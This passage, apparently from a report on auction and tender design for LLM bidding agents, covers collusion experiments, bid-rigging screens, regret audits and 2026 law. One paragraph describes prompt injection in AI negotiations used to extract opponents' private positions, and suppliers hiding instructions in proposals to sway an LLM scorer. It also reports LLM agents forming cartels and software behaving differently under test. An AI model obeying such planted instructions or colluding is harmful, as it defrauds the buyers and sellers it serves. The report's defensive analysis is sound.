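In all six cases, the buyer did worse by keeping its discretion. In the third row, a preference worth only 10 cost the buyer 58. Collusion was less common with more suppliers, a lower ceiling or a smaller preference.

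The simplest remedy is to ask for sealed bids, so that nobody can respond to a rival's price. A buyer that wants open bidding can promise to take the lowest bid, or assign a monetary value to differences in quality beforehand. For example, if a supplier's better quality should save 3% in recalls, that supplier gets a 3% price preference. This is hard in practice, because the purchasing manager often doesn't have the final say, and the engineers and senior managers would have to agree on the values before the auction.

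### Letting a model score the tenders

A buyer might hand that final judgement to a language model, which can read hundreds of pages of technical proposals. If the model scores the proposals after open bidding, by criteria that suppliers can't predict, it recreates the uncertainty that kept prices high in the experiment. The same proposal can also get different scores on different runs, which adds to the uncertainty.

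The buyer can avoid the problem by scoring the proposals before bidding starts. It publishes the criteria and the monetary value of each, has the model score the proposals without seeing any prices, and has a person check the results. It then makes the scores final and tells each supplier its own price credit before opening the bidding. Used this way, a model could even help, because it makes scoring every proposal early much less work.

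Suppliers will try to influence the scorer. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a successful entry in a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. The entry used prompt injection (planting instructions in text that another model will read) to make opponents reveal their private positions. A supplier could hide similar instructions in a proposal, so the person who checks the scores should look at the highest ones most carefully.

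### LLM agents as suppliers

The most direct test of LLM bidders in a real tender system uses China's national drug procurement. The government guarantees a volume of sales, sets a ceiling price, and awards the volume to the several lowest bidders. *ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds seven rounds of this procurement, with 325 drugs and 2,267 drug-firm pairings. It compares agents running on Qwen3-235B with reinforcement-learning programs and fixed rules.

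The LLM agents' bids identified 66% of the real winners, against 64% for the fixed rules and 75% for the reinforcement-learning programs, which also made more profit. Bids rose with the ceiling price and fell when the government guaranteed a larger volume. In one round of procurement, LLM agents with low costs bid 36% of the ceiling on average, and those with high costs bid 57%. These responses are sensible, but the experiment used a single-round setting, so it couldn't show whether LLM suppliers learn to keep prices high.

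*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used repeated sealed-bid auctions. One LLM supplier offered products of varying design to 24 customers whose tastes it had to guess. It competed against three simple programs that raised their margins after a win and cut them after a loss. After each auction, everyone learned the winner, the winning product and its price, but not the losing bids.

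Of the 11 models tested, Opus 4.6 earned the most, with $2,976 over about 79 rounds. A bidder with perfect hindsight would have earned more than three times as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% of auctions, compared with 68% for Opus 4.6, but earned less because it charged too little. When models reasoned for longer, they lost fewer auctions that they could have won at a profit, but they underpriced more. Underpricing benefits the buyer unless the supplier runs short of money. Each market had only one LLM, so the experiment did not test whether several would collude.

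The closest evidence that LLM bidders can collude without communicating comes from Tolety's Dutch auctions, where small groups of bidders waited for higher payouts. The sellers in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* formed cartels, but they could send each other messages.

### Bargaining instead of bidding

Companies often negotiate small contracts one by one because an auction isn't worth the trouble. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM buyers and suppliers, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The supplier could make each unit for 30 and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The buyer and supplier took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for at most ten rounds.

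In the main set, where each model bargained with itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible gains. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, though a round between agents lasts only seconds. Weaker models were less safe to use:

| Models | Share of possible gains | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest from each company | 98.9% | 0.0% |
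| Middle | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The prompts had told every agent to reject such contracts. A supplier's agent that makes this mistake in a tender will win and may then fail to deliver, so a buyer should question very low bids as well as high ones.

How buyer and seller split the gains depended heavily on which company made the models. When models bargained with themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. Results from Anthropic's market for second-hand goods had suggested that a stronger model gets better terms. Liang and Xu found this within a family of models, but not between families. Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the gains.

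The instructions mattered even more. Each agent's prompt stated how much both sides lost by waiting, and these losses explained 90% of the variation that the experimenters' choices produced in the split. A company can write any degree of patience into its agent's prompt, however much it actually loses by waiting. Bargaining therefore exposes a buyer to its supplier's choice of model and prompt in a way that a tender with several honest bidders doesn't.

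### Purchasing agents in use

By mid-2026, agents were mostly working for buyers. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate small contracts across thousands of suppliers, and that vendors such as Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large companies. According to PYMNTS, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale and the terms they negotiate are binding, but rules on how much authority the agents should have still lag behind their use.

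Most of these systems negotiate rather than bid in tenders. Companies typically add checks that the experiments left out, such as cost databases and human approval. Much less public evidence shows suppliers using LLMs to price their tenders, though a buyer wouldn't necessarily know if they did. A buyer that uses an agent should keep its true maximum price out of the agent's prompt where possible, since opponents have tricked agents into revealing such figures.

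### A worked tender

Suppose a city needs ten similar stretches of road resurfaced every year, and three suppliers can do the work. A supplier's cost is the same for each of the ten contracts and is equally likely to fall anywhere from £80,000 to £120,000. The suppliers may use LLM agents, and the city doesn't know which ones.

#### Format

The city should take sealed bids and pay the winner its own bid. With only three suppliers, each could closely follow the others' bids in an open auction. Sealed bids prevent them from responding to each other until next year's tender. The first-price rule also gives a member of a bidding ring something to gain by cheating on the ring. The payment rule is the least certain of the city's choices, because nobody has tested LLM suppliers in repeated second-price tenders.

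The city should set a minimum quality standard and publish a few credits, such as 2 off the price for a longer guarantee, so suppliers know what they are competing on. It scores quality before opening the prices.

#### Ceiling price

The best ceiling depends on what happens if nobody bids below it. The table gives the city's average cost per contract when it can fall back on a standing offer at 120, and when it has no such offer and delay costs it the equivalent of 200. When suppliers collude, they let the one with the lowest costs bid the ceiling.

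| Ceiling | No acceptable bid | Fallback 120: compete | Fallback 120: collude | Fallback 200: compete | Fallback 200: collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0% | 100.0 | 120.0 | 100.0 | 120.0 |
| 110 | 1.6% | 99.6 | 110.2 | 100.9 | 111.4 |
| 100 | 12.5% | 98.8 | 102.5 | 108.8 | 112.5 |

If the city has a firm standing offer, it should choose 100. If it doesn't, 110 costs it almost nothing when the suppliers compete and saves it nearly 9 per contract when they collude. Most cities can't be sure of such an offer, so 110 is the safer choice. The city should base the underlying estimate on engineers' assessments and the price of materials, since past bids may already be too high.

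#### Lots

The city should offer two lots of five contracts on the same day. Ten separate tenders spread over the year would give suppliers ten chances to take turns or retaliate, and three suppliers could easily share three lots. With two lots, at least one of the three gets no work, so suppliers trying to collude without communicating have to settle who sits out. This makes collusion harder to start, but not much harder to sustain. If the suppliers have equal costs and can each handle all the work, sharing three lots requires a d of 0.67 and rotating two requires 0.72, both below the 0.9 that a firm meeting its rivals once a year may well have. A single lot of ten would exclude any supplier that can staff only five contracts.

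Limiting each supplier to one lot could keep more of them in business. Ignoring the ceiling, however, it would raise the average price from 100 to 110 even with honest bidders, because only the most expensive supplier would lose. If one supplier left instead, the remaining two would charge 106.7. The limit is therefore not worth imposing to keep one supplier, but it is if both losers would otherwise leave, because the last supplier could charge the ceiling. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) describes an earlier model with the same trade-off, in which splitting the work among several low bidders does worse in a single auction but can do better over time.

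The winner should also need permission to subcontract to a losing bidder. Otherwise a ring could use subcontracts to pay its members for staying out.

#### Disclosure

The public has a right to know who got the work and what it cost, so the city should publish the winner and price of each lot. It should keep the losing bids confidential until after the next tender, if the law allows, and give each loser its own quality scores. The losers then know what price they had to beat, but the winner doesn't learn how much more it could have charged. With three suppliers, this hides only some of the information, because a supplier that had expected to win will know that another supplier undercut it. The city should still store every bid with its submission time, because tests for bid rigging also use the losing bids.

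## Test the design before use and monitor the bids afterwards

Much of the evidence for the designs recommended so far comes from old models or from software that isn't a language model, so it may not hold for current LLM bidders. An auctioneer can reduce this uncertainty by testing its rules on current models before the sale. Afterwards it can check the real bids for signs of collusion, but most of those signs also have innocent explanations. Competition law often doesn't cover bidders who never made an agreement, so the auctioneer also needs to write its own remedies into the auction rules.

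### A test procedure

*Engineering Simplicity* is a good model for the software. Each of its auctions is a complete scenario that anyone can reproduce from a random seed and a prompt template, and ordinary code works out who wins and what they pay. An auctioneer could proceed like this:

1. Choose four or five current models that real bidders are likely to use. Run each against copies of itself and in mixtures.
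2. Write at least three neutral prompts that explain the rules and ask for maximum profit, without hinting that low or high bids are better. (One such hint cost the seller more than a fifth of its revenue in Fish and colleagues' auctions.) Add one prompt that somebody has tuned for profit, because real bidders will do that.
3. Draw values or costs from realistic data, such as resale prices or engineers' estimates, and use the same draws for every design.
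4. Check the software with scripted bidders. Those that follow the equilibrium should produce the competitive revenue. Then reproduce a published result with the chosen models, as Garra did with Fish and colleagues' pricing game before testing any remedies.
5. Run each design as a one-off auction, then as a series between the same bidders. The series should be about as long as the real one.
6. Vary the format, the feedback and the number of bidders, one at a time.
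7. Report average revenue as a share of the competitive benchmark, and how much it varied between runs.

If revenue falls only in the series, a forced undercut can show whether the bidders retaliate.

The auctioneer should measure revenue over the last part of each series rather than wait for the bids to converge. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* counted prices as settled once any two sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row. Bidders who take turns winning would never meet that condition, because one bids high while the other bids low.

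Each 1,000-period run in that study took 48 to 72 hours, or three to four minutes per period. At that speed, a series of 50 auctions takes about three hours, and many series can run at once. But testing every combination of four designs, two group sizes, five line-ups of models and four prompts 20 times would require 3,200 series, so it makes sense to start with a few repeats and drop the worst designs early.

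### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a port sells a berth every week to three regular bidders, whose values can fall anywhere from 0 to 12. Without a reserve price, competitive revenue is 6 under either payment rule. The percentages in this table are invented, and each is a share of that revenue.

| Design | One-off auctions | Series of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, all bids published | 110% | 78% |
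| First-price, only the minimum bid to win | 110% | 89% |
| Sealed second-price, only the minimum bid to win | 88% | 85% |
| First-price, only the minimum bid to win, reserve of 6 | 114% | 101% |

The second-price auction falls 12% short even in one-off sales, where bidders have no later sales to consider. Most of its shortfall therefore comes from weak bidding, which clearer instructions might fix. Publishing all the bids does no harm in one-off sales but a lot of harm in the series, which suggests that the bidders are reacting to each other.

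The port should choose the last design, which has the reserve. This design earns only 95% of its own benchmark, which is the competitive revenue of 6.38 with a reserve of 6. But the port cares about money, and using one benchmark for all the designs makes the amounts they earn comparable.

Chance could explain some of these gaps. Suppose each figure averages 20 series, and series with the same design vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two designs is then

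√(10²/20 + 10²/20) = 3.2 points

The 11-point gap between the first two designs is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The 4-point gap between the second and third could easily be luck. Using the same draws of values for both designs can reduce the standard error. If the difference between matched series has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the standard error falls to 1.1, and the 4-point gap becomes convincing. The auctioneer should calculate the standard error from the number of series, not the number of auctions, because the 50 auctions in a series affect one another.

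### What simulation can and can't settle

Simulation is better at ranking designs than at predicting revenue. Shah and colleagues found that most of their LLM bidders did worst in the same formats as people do, even where the sizes of the errors differed. In Rawat's simulations, though, the better format depended on the type of bidding software, so a ranking applies only to bidders like those in the test. If one design does best with nearly all the models and prompts, the auctioneer can be fairly confident in it. If the best design varies, the one with the best worst-case result is a sensible choice.

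The port shouldn't budget for an 11% loss, because real bidders have human supervisors, private instructions and information that the simulation lacks, and their vendors may update the models a week after the test.

A clean test result also doesn't prove that a design is safe. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that tests can cover only a small fraction of the situations a pricing algorithm will meet, and warn that software can behave differently when it is being tested, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The auctioneer therefore also has to check the real bids.

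### Screens for bid rigging

A screen is a statistical check for patterns that are common under collusion and rare under competition. Halvorson (2026) explains in *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* that officials miss these patterns because they review purchases one at a time, while collusion shows up only across many purchases and years. When the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General checked a set of highway contracts, a third or more showed signs of bids meant to lose. The cost was about $1.19 billion, and the agencies already had all the data needed to spot the problem.

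Four screens are common:

- **Low variance.** Bids of 100, 101 and 102 have a standard deviation of 1% of their mean, whereas bids of 90, 101 and 112 have one of 11%. Colluders often bid unusually close together.
- **Rotation.** The winners take turns more regularly than chance would explain.
- **Stable market shares.** Each firm wins much the same share of the work every year, even when costs change.
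- **Correlated bids.** Two firms' bids move together, or in opposite directions, after the analyst has removed the effect of known costs.

In August 2026, a jury in Oklahoma convicted an erosion-control company and two of its staff over a conspiracy that targeted more than $100 million of public contracts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the defendants and their competitors divided contracts by region, and either deliberately bid too high or didn't bid. The conspiracy lasted from September 2017 to April 2023, so an auctioneer that deletes its bid records after three years could miss most of a conspiracy that long.

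### A worked screen

Suppose two road builders, Ada and Ben, have bid against each other for six contracts. The amounts are invented and given in thousands of pounds. The margin is the bid minus the engineer's cost estimate.

| Contract | Estimate | Ada's bid | Ben's bid | Ada's margin | Ben's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 119 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 200 | 236 | 220 | 18% | 10% |
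| 3 | 100 | 111 | 118 | 11% | 18% |
| 4 | 300 | 357 | 327 | 19% | 9% |
| 5 | 200 | 218 | 234 | 9% | 17% |
| 6 | 100 | 117 | 111 | 17% | 11% |

The correlation between the bids is 0.99, but that means nothing, because a bigger job costs both firms more. The margins remove this effect. Both average 14%, so on contract 1 Ada is 4 points below her average and Ben is 5 above his. Multiplying these deviations for each contract and adding up the products gives −97. The squared deviations add up to 100 for each firm, so the correlation between the margins is

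−97 / √(100 × 100) = −0.97

If the two firms set their margins independently, the correlation should be near zero. With six contracts, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 750, assuming that margins follow a normal distribution. It is negative because the firm due to lose each contract bids high. Firms that raise their bids together would produce a positive correlation. The winners also alternate perfectly, which equally matched firms would do by chance one time in 32.

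This still doesn't prove collusion, because Ada may have an honest reason to bid high. If winning a contract keeps her crews busy, the next job costs her more. The auctioneer could check whether the alternation continues when the contracts are far enough apart for her crews to finish. The correlation could also be a coincidence. Thirty firms make 435 pairs, so even if none of them colluded, an auctioneer who searched them all would find a correlation this strong in about half of such searches.

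### Audits based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a different check, which looks at one firm at a time and calculates its regret, meaning how much more money it could have made by acting differently. They designed it for sellers that post prices, but the idea also applies to auctions. In the earlier example, two bidders keep bidding 5 for an item worth 10 in a first-price auction. Each has a regret of about 2.5 per auction, because it could have earned that much more by bidding 5.01 if the other's bids had stayed the same.

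The audit doesn't need evidence of an agreement between bidders, because it measures regret, the extra profit a bidder could have earned by bidding differently. A bidder that competes well has almost no regret because it is already close to its best response. If a bidder passes up easy profit for hundreds of rounds, it is either bidding badly or holding back for fear of how its rivals would react.

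The exact measure is called calibrated regret. Let pₜ be a seller's price in round t, and uₜ(p) the profit it would have made in that round at price p. Over T rounds, calibrated regret is

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge 0.60 wherever the seller charged 0.66". A weaker test compares the seller's profit only with what a single fixed price would have earned, and some colluders can pass it. In one example, a seller who can recognise customers with little to spend charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else a collusive 0.66. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes the weaker test. It still fails the calibrated test, because it would have earned more by charging the other customers 0.60.

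The auditor needs each round's price, the resulting sales, and the probability with which the algorithm chose each price. The random variation in prices lets the auditor estimate what other prices would have earned. The original audit required every possible price to have some chance of being chosen. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped that condition by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tried. An LLM bidder's bids don't come with probabilities, but an auditor with the stored prompt and the same version of the model could estimate them by running the prompt 100 times and counting how often each bid appears.

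The refined audit comes with a guarantee of accuracy if the number of rounds is at least

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, r the regret the auditor will tolerate, α the accepted chance of error, and π the smallest probability of any price the algorithm uses. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerance of 0.05, a 5% chance of error and a π of 10%, that is about 80 million rounds. The formula is cautious, and the simulation in the same paper used only a million. Even so, this version of the audit suits advertising auctions much better than road contracts.

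An auctioneer needs less data because it sees every bid and can calculate directly what a different bid would have earned. According to Hartline, Wang and Zhang, a procurement test that Chassang and colleagues published in 2022 works this way. In the road example, if Ada had bid 8% above the estimate on the three contracts she lost, she would have won them all and earned £48,000 more. But that assumes her costs matched the estimates. If busy crews had raised her costs on those contracts by 10%, the same bids would have lost her money.

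The main weakness of these audits is uncertainty about costs, because a seller passes if its regret is low at even one cost the auditor considers plausible. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning sellers that settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. An auditor who considered 0.30 plausible and allowed regret of up to 0.006 would have passed that seller.

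An honest firm that bids badly can also fail the audit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang consider this a minor problem, since good pricing algorithms are easy to get and a firm has no good business reason to use a bad one. Their argument is less convincing for LLM bidders, because GPT-4o regularly bid below its value in one-off second-price auctions, where it gained nothing by doing so.

### False alarms

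LLM bidders are more likely to trigger the variance screen by accident than any other screen. *Sticky Collusion* includes a double auction in which five LLM sellers could chat and were under pressure to keep their margins up. In every session, all five asked the same price every hour, so the screen would have flagged every session. Yet only one session traded well above the competitive price of $90, at $97.13. The others traded between $86.68 and $90.50. Even after the experimenters wiped some sellers' memory, those sellers kept to the same price by copying it from the public record of trades. The sellers may well have agreed on a price, but in most sessions this did buyers little or no harm.

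| Suspicious pattern | Innocent cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Bids very close together | Common costs, or copies of one model | Are prices high compared with independent cost estimates? |
| Winners alternate | The last winner has spent its budget or has no spare crews | Does the pattern survive when budgets and crews are free? |
| Stable shares | Fixed budgets or capacity | Do shares move when a budget changes? |
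| Correlated margins | A cost missing from the estimates, such as the price of asphalt | Does the correlation disappear after adding that cost? |
| High regret | Weak bidding | Does the same model bid equally badly in one-off auctions? |

Even a fairly accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 groups of bidders collude, and that a screen catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 40 colluding groups and 95 honest ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are real. If a second screen has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 77% of the groups flagged by both are colluding. Screens for bid rotation and correlated margins don't make independent mistakes, because busy crews can cause both patterns among honest bidders.

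The test software can help estimate the false-alarm rate for LLM bidders. In one-off auctions without messages, the bidders can't be colluding, so any group the variance screen flags is a false alarm. To estimate the false-alarm rate for rotation, the auctioneer would have to simulate a series of auctions with scripted honest bidders that have realistic budgets and capacity.

### Why tacit collusion is usually legal

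If the screens and the audit both point to two LLM bidders that have kept their bids low for a year without exchanging a message, their conduct would usually be legal in the United States. A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court in 1993 called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but only with further evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions.

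Part of the reason is that a remedy is hard to find. Hartline, Long and Zhang quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors would react. A court could hardly order Ada to forget that Ben will respond to her bids. Such an order might be easier to give to software, and regret audits are one attempt to make that possible, but no US law requires them.

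European law leaves slightly more room to act against tacit coordination. The European Commission (2026), in its September guidelines on abuse of dominance, says that several companies can hold a dominant position together, and that the same principles may apply to buyers. Bidders in a sale are buyers. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the Commission has rarely acted against collective dominance based on tacit coordination, but says enforcement may be justified in some situations, such as when companies use algorithms. The Commission would still have to show that the companies had abused their position.

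### What enforcers and lawmakers did in 2026

The US Justice Department says its existing rules apply to software. Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that cases depend on whether competitors agreed with one another, not on whether they used a spreadsheet or a large language model. For example, if two competitors feed confidential data into the same model and follow its recommendations, and each understands that its data will shape the other's prices, the department might see an agreement. Glad noted that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, but said the speech did not announce a theory for bringing charges. In September, Glad told companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go", according to Morrison Foerster.

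Courts have not yet tested criminal law on pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*. Civil cases have gone further. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a claim in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through a shared pricing platform. The plaintiffs say the hotels gave the platform current private data, knew their rivals did too, and nearly always followed the recommended prices. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that this was the first time a federal appeals court had let such a claim proceed. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels.

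Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among courts that these claims can go ahead only if rivals pooled private information through the software. By that test, two bidders would be at risk if they let one vendor combine their values, but probably not if they used separate copies of the same model.

The new state laws don't change this much:

- **California.** Since January 1, 2026, AB 325 has banned using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law covers public as well as private competitor data, but legislative staff said it would not affect businesses that use their own pricing software, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*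 adds that a companion change makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case started. Lawyers whose article PYMNTS summarised think the law may reach little further than the old one, because a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion.
- **New Jersey.** The FAIR Act, which the governor signed on July 20, 2026, takes effect in July 2027. It bars landlords from using tools that combine competitors' private data, and DLA Piper (2026) counts New Jersey as the fourth state to regulate such tools for rents. It doesn't cover auctions.

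In *AI agents*, a summary of its July 2026 opinion, France's Autorité de la concurrence reports that companies and other organisations it consulted raised the risk of algorithmic collusion. The competition authority thinks this could happen in online shopping if agents begin to take part in price negotiations. It recommends fully applying existing law, trying non-binding guidance first, and making any new rules at EU level. It also found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents, so rival bidders will often share a supplier.

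### What the auction rules can do

An auctioneer can change its own auction without proving that bidders agreed to collude. It should state in advance, in the conditions of sale or tender, when it may cancel, re-tender, change the format or exclude a bidder. Public buyers must also follow procurement law, which often limits the grounds for exclusion.

**Changing the next auction** is the mildest response, and it doesn't require accusing anyone. The change should suit the likely cause. If winners rotate, the auctioneer can offer fewer lots or improve the reserve price. If bidders retaliate, the auctioneer can hide more of the results. If bidders do just as badly in one-off tests, the auctioneer should rewrite the instructions.

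**Cancelling and re-tendering** makes sense when the price is bad and something about the second attempt will differ, such as an extra bidder or a lower ceiling. Suppose suppliers charge £100,000 for a road contract when they compete and £120,000 when they collude. On the invented figures above, a flag from one screen means a 30% chance of collusion. If a redesigned tender would restore competition half the time, the expected saving is 0.3 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £3,000. The city should cancel only if the delay would cost less than that. If a second, independent screen also flagged the tender and raised the chance to 77%, the expected saving would be £7,700.

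The auctioneer should decide whether to cancel before it publishes any bids, because otherwise suppliers start the second tender knowing what their rivals offered. The auctioneer also needs a written reason for cancelling, such as a price worse than an independent estimate by a stated percentage. An auctioneer that can cancel whenever it dislikes the price in effect has a secret reserve price, and bidders may decide that an offer isn't worth preparing.

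Excluding a bidder, like fining one, should require proof of a breach. Exclusion also removes a competitor, which would raise the average price in the city's road tender by about 7% even if the two remaining suppliers were honest. When the evidence is only statistical, it would be better to suspend the agent and let the company bid by hand or with different software.

If the auctioneer suspects that bidders have actually agreed to collude, it should go to the competition authority before asking them for an explanation, because a warning gives them time to delete evidence. LLM bidders can leave a lot of evidence. Glad pointed out that every query to a bidding assistant built on a language model leaves a log. Those logs usually belong to the bidder or its vendor, so the auction rules should require both to keep them for several years and hand them over to an investigator.

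The rules should describe the kinds of evidence the auctioneer will use and how a bidder can appeal, but not the exact thresholds. If bidders knew that a screen flagged standard deviations below 3%, they could tell their agents to spread their losing bids a little wider.
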